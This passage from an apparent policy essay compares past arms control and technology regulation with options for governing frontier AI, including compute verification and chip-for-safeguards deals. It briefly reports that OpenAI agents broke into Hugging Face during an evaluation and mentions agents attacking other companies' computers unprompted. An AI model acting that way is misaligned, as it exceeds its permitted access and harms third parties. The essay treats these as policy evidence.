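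But the idea that Finland could do without mines lasted only until its politicians became more afraid of Russia. A country's need for a technology probably limits what campaigners can achieve, and that need can grow again. This is discouraging for anyone who wants states to give up frontier AI altogether, because no major government thinks it can do without it. The lesson applies less to narrower restrictions. Nobody needs an AI system that attacks other companies' computers without being told to, for example, so governments would lose little by banning the deployment of such systems.

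### How much the sample can show

All of these cases became open disputes, which makes them easy to study but unrepresentative. If a government and its armed forces quietly agree on a technology, there are no hearings or lawsuits to examine. A sample of disputes will therefore make positions look less stable, and domestic politics more important, than they usually are. Most of the cases are also American, and they leave out secret cyber operations that legislators never heard about.

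The twelve American executive rules are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they did not fail independently. They all ended under presidents who took over from the other party in 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, five in Trump's first term and four in his second. If Trump is unusually inclined to cancel his predecessors' rules, this record overstates how fragile executive rules will be under other presidents.

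One way to reduce this bias is to study every case of a kind instead of choosing the interesting ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, did this for arms control by listing 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms and checking the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out technologies such as microprocessors and electricity because states had little to gain from limiting them, even though including them would have made the theory look better. One weakness of their method is that they had to judge the features of each technology while knowing how most of the negotiations had turned out.

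### Does public opinion move leaders?

The experiment on soldiers' views shows what changes public opinion, but not whether public opinion influences politicians. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested two ways it might, through leaders responding to opinion while in office or through voters choosing leaders who already agree with them.

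To test the first, they wrote to 288 current and former members of Israel's parliament, and 87 (30 percent) replied. In the scenario, set out in their *Supplementary Information*, ten armed terrorists come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border, some escape back into Lebanon, and the government considers attacking their bases. The security establishment is divided. Each member read a randomly assigned version in which more than 75 percent of voters either supported or opposed the attack, and citizens were demonstrating and writing letters. Members were more willing to attack when the public was in favour. They also thought that a government that defied public opinion would suffer serious political damage.

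To test the second, the researchers asked Israeli citizens in 2016 to choose between invented parties, and Americans in 2017 to choose between invented candidates, whose policies and personal details varied at random. Security policy mattered to voters as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

The experiment on legislators is the more direct evidence, but it is small. With about 43 members in each group, a gap of less than roughly 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of those who replied had left parliament, so they had no seat to lose, and 40 percent belonged to left-wing parties, compared with 26 percent of everyone the researchers had hoped to reach. The scenario also gave members an unusually clear signal about a military attack, whereas voters rarely protest over the rules for a technology.

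Other evidence suggests that politicians think much as the public does. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites a 2022 review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that compared how ordinary people and elites responded in 162 paired experiments. The effects went in the same direction in over 98 percent of the pairs and were of similar size in almost 90 percent. But other studies have found larger gaps on nuclear weapons, and elites may also differ from the public on other specialised military questions.

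For AI, it also matters what people have in mind when they answer polls. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, describes three ways people may judge military AI: by their opinion of AI in general, by the moral problem of machines killing, or by their views on military force. If the first is right, using a chatbot every day could influence opinion on weapons, and a campaign about killer robots would reach only part of the public. The 80 percent majority for AI safety rules in Gallup's survey is larger than the majority in the Israeli scenario. But until those voters also write letters and vote on the issue, legislators have less reason to fear them.

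### Why some limits are hard to verify

Public support does not help much if governments cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this problem depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military and civilian versions, and on how widely armed forces and industry use it, which they call integration. Inspectors need closer access to catch cheating when the versions look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

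| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because the inspections that would make an agreement there trustworthy are the ones states refuse. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

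A technology can move from one category to another as its civilian and military uses become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites too, because civilian and military rockets used the same boosters and pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it kept its military missiles in underground silos and launched its space rockets from well-known open sites, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons as spacecraft gained the ability to dock with one another, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

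Vaynman and Volpe are less convincing when they argue that the Biological Weapons Convention supports their theory because it works badly. This makes it harder for any agreement in the dead zone to count against the theory. They also set domestic politics aside to isolate the effect of technology, although the two are connected. In 2001, drug companies and intelligence agencies lobbied to protect their secrets from inspectors. A widely used technology has more owners, so more people at home have a reason to oppose inspections.

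Some researchers expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie only in its code, and states will not show rivals code that many of their other systems rely on. They suggest regulating what states do with a technology instead of what they possess, but other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

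Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful because he concentrates on verifying the training of the largest models and leaves aside most uses of AI. Such training requires huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. He writes that each nuclear item governments control has between 6 and 59 suppliers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the chip's work, which would reduce the conflict between catching cheats and keeping secrets.

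Belfield and his opponents disagree mainly about whether the frontier will stay this visible. He concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if training needed much less computing power or could be spread over many sites. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years. Monitoring data centres could therefore show who trains the most advanced models, but not who matches them a few years later. It also would not show whether a declared model was safe. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation, not in a secret training run.

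### Which patterns carry over to frontier AI

Statutes are harder to undo than executive rules, and this should hold for American AI policy too. When Belfield wrote in September 2024 that frontier AI regulation was government policy in the United States, much of that policy was Biden's executive order, which Trump cancelled four months later. But AI changes much faster than embryo research. Scientists took decades to come near Britain's 14-day limit, while dozens of models exceeded the EU's threshold in under two years. An AI law will therefore need a regulator that can adjust the details, as Britain's embryo regulator does. This makes the law easier to weaken, since a hostile government can choose who runs the regulator.

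Courts will probably change the substance of AI rules more than they did for drones. More than a billion people use AI, so the country where a developer can be sued has many possible plaintiffs, and judges need not examine a military operation. Developers can also sue, as Anthropic did. Information may be harder to get than in the drone cases, because American law lets agencies withhold companies' confidential business information, and the government could use that exemption to keep the framework for early access to models secret.

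The armed forces' near-veto applies only partly to frontier AI. Governments own their mines and drones, but private companies own the leading AI models and know the most about them, so legislators are likely to defer to company experts on technical questions. So far the companies have disagreed in public, as retired American officers did over mines, so legislators can choose whom to believe. The armed forces would probably become much more active if a proposal limited military use. The EU avoided that conflict by exempting military systems, and Britain and the United States may have to do the same to pass a law on civilian AI.

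Campaigners have a harder task with AI than with landmines, because landmines don't benefit the civilians they injure, while people who use AI every day do benefit from it and few have seen it do serious harm. Project Ploughshares adds that the damage from new technologies is often indirect, and suggests that campaigners describe what happens to patients when a cyberattack disables a hospital. But near misses may be enough to persuade legislators. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, but within months it had changed the debate in Congress and the British Parliament, much as the laboratory accidents of 2014 led to the pause in flu research.

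New threats are likely to matter more for AI than in any of the earlier cases, because a new model can change governments' fears within weeks. Mythos led the Trump administration to tighten its position. A Chinese model that overtook the American ones could have the opposite effect and give companies a strong argument for lifting restrictions. Legislatures might well agree, since they have readily loosened other rules. An AI norm could therefore face its first serious challenge within a year or two, whereas Finland stayed in the mine ban for fourteen years.

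### Three routes to a shared norm

Democracies could adopt similar domestic rules and connect them later. In Belfield's account, governments would first require companies to report large training runs, then to submit risk assessments and accept audits, and finally to get approval before releasing a model. An international agency would check that each country's system met a common standard. The EU, California and New York already require the largest developers to publish or submit safety frameworks. Starting small has a precedent, since less strict agreements preceded all six treaties that Project Ploughshares examined.

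American politics is the main obstacle. Trump could veto a federal law, and British ministers hesitate to legislate before the United States does. Ho and colleagues also warn that international standards may not keep up with the technology and that countries need a reason to take part. Governments already hear that regulation will hand the lead to a rival, and that argument is more persuasive if the rules bind democracies but not China.

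Governments could agree on a narrow rule that bans a few kinds of conduct by any developer, such as running a system it cannot shut down or concealing an attack by its own agents. This follows Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour. Britain's ban on reproductive cloning passed within days because it was this narrow, whereas the attempt at a broader UN treaty failed. Andy Burnham's proposed G20 code could start with a rule of this kind.

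The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it might refuse even a narrow rule. Other countries could go ahead without the United States, as Canada and its partners did on landmines. But many signatories of the landmine treaty had mines to give up, while nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. A coalition without the United States or China could regulate what companies sell in its markets but not what they do in their own laboratories. Agreement on wording may also not be enough, since governments have endorsed the UN's cyber norms but disagree about when they may enter a foreign computer.

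**Chips in exchange for safeguards.** Belfield also proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. Unlike the other two routes, this would give governments a reason to join. The United States already controls exports of these chips, so it has the legal means to begin.

It would have to give up some control in return. If an international agency decided which countries qualified, the president could no longer use chip exports as freely to reward friends or pressure rivals. Other countries would also expect inspectors to visit American data centres, and the companies and intelligence agencies that use them could object for the same reasons their counterparts objected to biological inspections in 2001. If the administration avoided the Senate by making the arrangement an executive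 rule, other governments would have to build their laws around an American promise that the next president could cancel. China has little reason to accept the terms if it can make enough of its own chips.
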